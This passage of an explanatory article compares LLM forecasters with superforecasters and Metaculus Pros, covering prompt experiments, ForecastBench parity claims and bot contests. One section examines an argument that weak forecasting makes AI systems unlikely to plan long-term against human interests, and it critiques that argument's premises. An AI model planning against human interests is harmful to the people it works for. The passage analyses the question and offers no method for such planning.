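| Start with a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the two harmful effects were statistically significant. A simpler analysis found three small benefits, the largest being 0.019. Combining instructions in a second experiment did not help either. A long superforecaster prompt from earlier research changed the score by −0.002, and a prompt written by superforecasters made it worse by 0.023. The second experiment included o1 and o1-mini, OpenAI models that work through a problem before answering, and the pattern was the same.

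In the main analysis, the improvement from even the best prompt was only about a tenth the size of GPT-4's deficit in the Cup. Prompts may be able to help more than they did in this experiment, because the models received no background notes and some questions were close to coin-flips. One was whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on December 15 than on December 8, which no prompt wording would make much easier to predict. But Halawi and colleagues did supply background notes, and they also found only a minor gain from searching for a better reasoning prompt.

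A prompt can also seem to work when the good score has another cause. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) tested prompts based on superforecasters' methods. One of its automated forecasters appeared to do well, but further analysis suggested that this was because the underlying model, Google's PaLM 2, tended to give low probabilities. That tendency improves scores when most of the events in a test do not happen.

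### The inference about dangerous planning

Schoenegger and Park also drew a conclusion about AI safety. They argued that GPT-4's poor forecasting strengthened the case that AI systems were, for the time being, unlikely to plan over the long term against human interests. The argument has three premises:

- An AI system that is good at long-term planning could be catastrophic if its goal conflicts with human well-being.
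- Good long-term planning requires accurate forecasts.
- The best AI systems forecast poorly.

Planning and forecasting are plausibly linked, but the Cup tested only part of the forecasting that a planner needs. A planner has to predict the consequences of its own actions, while the Cup's questions were about events that GPT-4 could not influence. GPT-4 also could not look up the news or change course when something went wrong, as a planner can. The Cup lasted three months, so it did not test forecasts about the distant future.

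GPT-4's low score is more reassuring if it came from poor reasoning about the future than if it came mainly from a lack of news. Poor reasoning would keep the danger low until someone built a better model, whereas anyone could fix much of the lack of news by connecting GPT-4 to a search engine. Without search, GPT-4 also scored 0.15 in the very next tournament, which suggests that the Cup had made it look weaker than it was.

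The premise that the best AI systems forecast poorly is the only one that depends on the date, because it described the leading model of 2023 and any new model could make it false. Schoenegger and Park therefore warned against complacency and urged researchers to keep monitoring how well AI systems forecast.

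## Have language models caught up with human forecasters?

By late 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether language models had caught up with human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that the best AI systems probably had. In Metaculus's contests, professional forecasters still finished ahead of the best bots (automated forecasters built around LLMs), but by so little that luck could explain it. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputed in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the institute had shown parity.

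### The parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test that gives entrants 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public statistics, such as whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

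Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters led ForecastBench in October 2025 with a Brier score of 0.081. The best LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The GPT-4 of 2023 scored 0.131, a much better score than its 0.20 in the 2023 Cup, but ForecastBench has easier questions. On half of its market questions, the market price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Most of the October scores also come from a leaderboard where models see that price before they answer.

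The researchers adjusted each of these Brier scores for question difficulty because the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had no questions in common. For market questions, they compared each forecaster's error with the market's. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The institute announced in July 2026 that language models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another LLM weigh their reasoning. The gap between this system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = .41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between .14 and .16, which is also too high to rule out equality, but a modest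 real deficit could easily produce such values.

The institute warned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and that the ranking could shift as more questions resolve. It also said the data were more consistent with AI matching the humans than with AI outperforming them.

By October the gap between superforecasters and the best AI had almost closed. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI on ForecastBench's newer index. On that index a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' score is far from perfect, and is about what a forecaster would get by putting 69% on the correct answer every time.

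### Whether the human score is a fair standard

The superforecasters' entry comes from one set of questions that 39 of them answered on July 21, 2024. Good Judgment's main objection is that AI systems improve every few months but are still compared with the same human forecasts. It adds that these forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. Its superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams forecast better than individuals.

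This is a good reason not to say that AI matches superforecasters at their best. But the benchmark compares AI with the panel's median forecast, not with an individual superforecaster. Harford describes the median's score of 68.9 as that of "the typical superforecaster", but a system that matched it would probably beat most of the panel's members.

Some superforecasters had doubts about the benchmark before any AI system reached parity. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat it by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of them thought an early win would mean little. One argued that if enough systems enter, a system will eventually pass the mark by chance. Chance could explain a single winner, but it explains less well why 17 entries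 ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in July, even allowing for several entries from one developer. However, the institute thinks LLMs may have an advantage on those questions, because they mostly require looking up data and calculating base rates.

New human forecasts would settle more of this than further argument about the adjustment. The institute promised another superforecaster round for fall 2026, and in mid-October Harford reported that it was still gathering forecasts. Good Judgment argued in advance that another one-off round would only postpone the problem. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and real decision-makers choose the questions.

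### Whether bots add anything to market prices

On market questions, GPT-4.5 did little more than copy the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention the problem.

The prices certainly matter. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on a forecasting forum, compared how bare models with no access to news scored when the institute ran them on the same questions with and without the price. Without the price they scored 51.5 on the index, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With it they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged, so their own adjustments lowered their scores on average.

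The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some mentioned them in their written reasoning, so the fair test is whether either side improved on the market. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is a strict standard because the price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 Brier points (p = .004) and the superforecaster median beat it by 0.017 (p = .017), but neither result is significant after correcting for the 527 tests.

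Dominus gives those two results more weight than they would have after the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but doubtful for Cassi. The institute had singled out Cassi's system because it topped the market questions, and Dominus then tested it on much of the same data. If the system keeps its lead on new questions, copying can't explain it, because a system that copied even the latest price would only tie with the market.

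Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* backtest on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market but no better, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when its forecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market gave it a chance in the low 90s. Forecasting a correct outcome at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, and the Fed makes about eight such decisions a year. The backtest is a reason to doubt that this system had an edge over the market on interest rates, but it is weak evidence about other systems or topics.

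### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids a frozen baseline by having people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Its team of ten Pros, paid forecasters with strong records on the site, faces the ten best bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots entered, and the Pros and bots had 99 questions in common. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.

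For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the bots' probability for the outcome that occurred divided by the Pros' probability for it. If the Pros gave an event 80%, the bots gave it 65.5%, and it happened, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.655/0.80), or about −20. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

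| Contest | Bots' average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of .935 for the latest gap, and the last interval in the table was calculated from that figure. That interval includes a clear win for either side. The change between spring and summer could also be due to chance (p = .784). The bots' large improvement against the Pros came between mid-2025 and early 2026, after a year of no visible progress.

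The average difference between the Pros and the bots in spring was near zero, but the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, while the bots tended to win by larger margins. By a sign test, which is not part of Metaculus's analysis, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The Pros were probably a little better on most questions, but lost nearly all of that advantage on a minority where the bots did much better.

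The human forecasters compare more favourably with the bots when ranked individually. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. The bot team's score also depends on careful selection of its members. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

These contests are the best evidence for the view that the gap is small, and they have made part of Good Judgment's case out of date. In July 2026 it cited Metaculus's statement that Pros had won every contest "by a large margin", but on September 2 Metaculus published the spring result under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Good Judgment's other reservation, that the contests test only short-range forecasting, still holds because all the questions resolve within months.

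### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup has kept the format of the Quarterly Cup that GPT-4 entered in 2023. Bots have climbed its rankings quickly:

| Season | Highest-placed bot | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Metaculus's bot using OpenAI's o1 | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic | 4th |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd |
| Summer 2026, as of August 20 | Laertes | 1st |

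In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reported that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Six weeks later a bot was leading, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five bots in the top ten. Some questions were still open, so the standings were not final.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros. A season has only 50 or 60 questions. When Mantic came eighth out of 549, Metaculus's Ben Wilson warned that the sample was small and most entrants were amateurs. Bots also answer nearly every question, which most people don't do. In spring 2026 a simple bot that Metaculus had built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those. De Neufville, who works with Preseen,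 compares the Cup to "exhibition results" and doesn't think it proves that bots equal the best human forecasters.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, claiming that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions and citing ForecastBench and a September 16 report in *The Economist* on the Cup. "Equal" is a fair reading of the evidence. AI forecasters have also beaten some people in some seasons, but neither ForecastBench nor the contests with the Pros has shown that they beat the best humans as a group.

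### Bare models and systems built around them

The top systems do more than prompt a chatbot once. GreeneiBot2, the best bot in the spring 2026 contest, ran several news and research services in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would determine a question's answer, and combined repeated forecasts. Simpler bots used to be competitive. In early 2025, a bot Metaculus built from OpenAI's o1, a standard prompt and a news service won the bot contest. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten.

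General-purpose language models have improved a great deal since 2023 but still trail expert forecasters. Janna Lu (2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they appeared to outscore the human crowd but fell well short of experts. Harford reports ForecastBench scores of just over 61 for general-purpose models and 62.8 for the general public. A year earlier, Bastani and colleagues had reported that several models had overtaken the public, but those models had access to market prices, which probably explains most of the discrepancy. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

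AI systems that match human forecasters on ordinary questions may not match them on every kind. Alexander describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, from about late 2025, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions and expected it to improve gradually. The best human and AI forecasters can also both be wrong. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and in September OpenAI published a solution to one.

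### People working with models

A model that forecasts worse than people can still help them. Schoenegger, Park and three colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), an experiment in which 991 people could consult an LLM while answering six forecasting questions. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to forecast like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

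Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. Surprisingly, the assistant designed to give bad, overconfident advice helped about as much as the one designed to give good advice. One unusual question partly explains this. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers found that difference only while exploring the data, so it needs a new test. The control group's model was also less capable and less willing to give numbers, so it is hard to tell whether people gained from the forecasts themselves or from having a better research assistant.

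With the bots of 2026 the more pressing question is whether people still improve the machine's forecast. The spring contest allows a rough estimate. If the Pros gave probability *a* to what happened and the bots gave *b*, a 50–50 blend beats the average of the two teams' scores by

100 × ln[(*a* + *b*) / (2√(*ab*))].

As with the Brier score, the gain grows with disagreement. The published interval implies that the head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, which puts the average gain at roughly half a point. The blend would then have finished about level with the Pros and about one point ahead of the bots. One point is the difference between assigning the correct outcome a probability of 70% and 70.7%.

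Besides averaging their forecasts with a bot's, people can check the bot's work for mistakes. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters cannot read some web pages that people can, and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters make. A person who catches one such mistake could keep a bot from giving a confident wrong answer, which worsens its score by far more than a point. Good Judgment says it always keeps people involved in its client work, while de Neufville considers it an open question how much human supervision bots still need.
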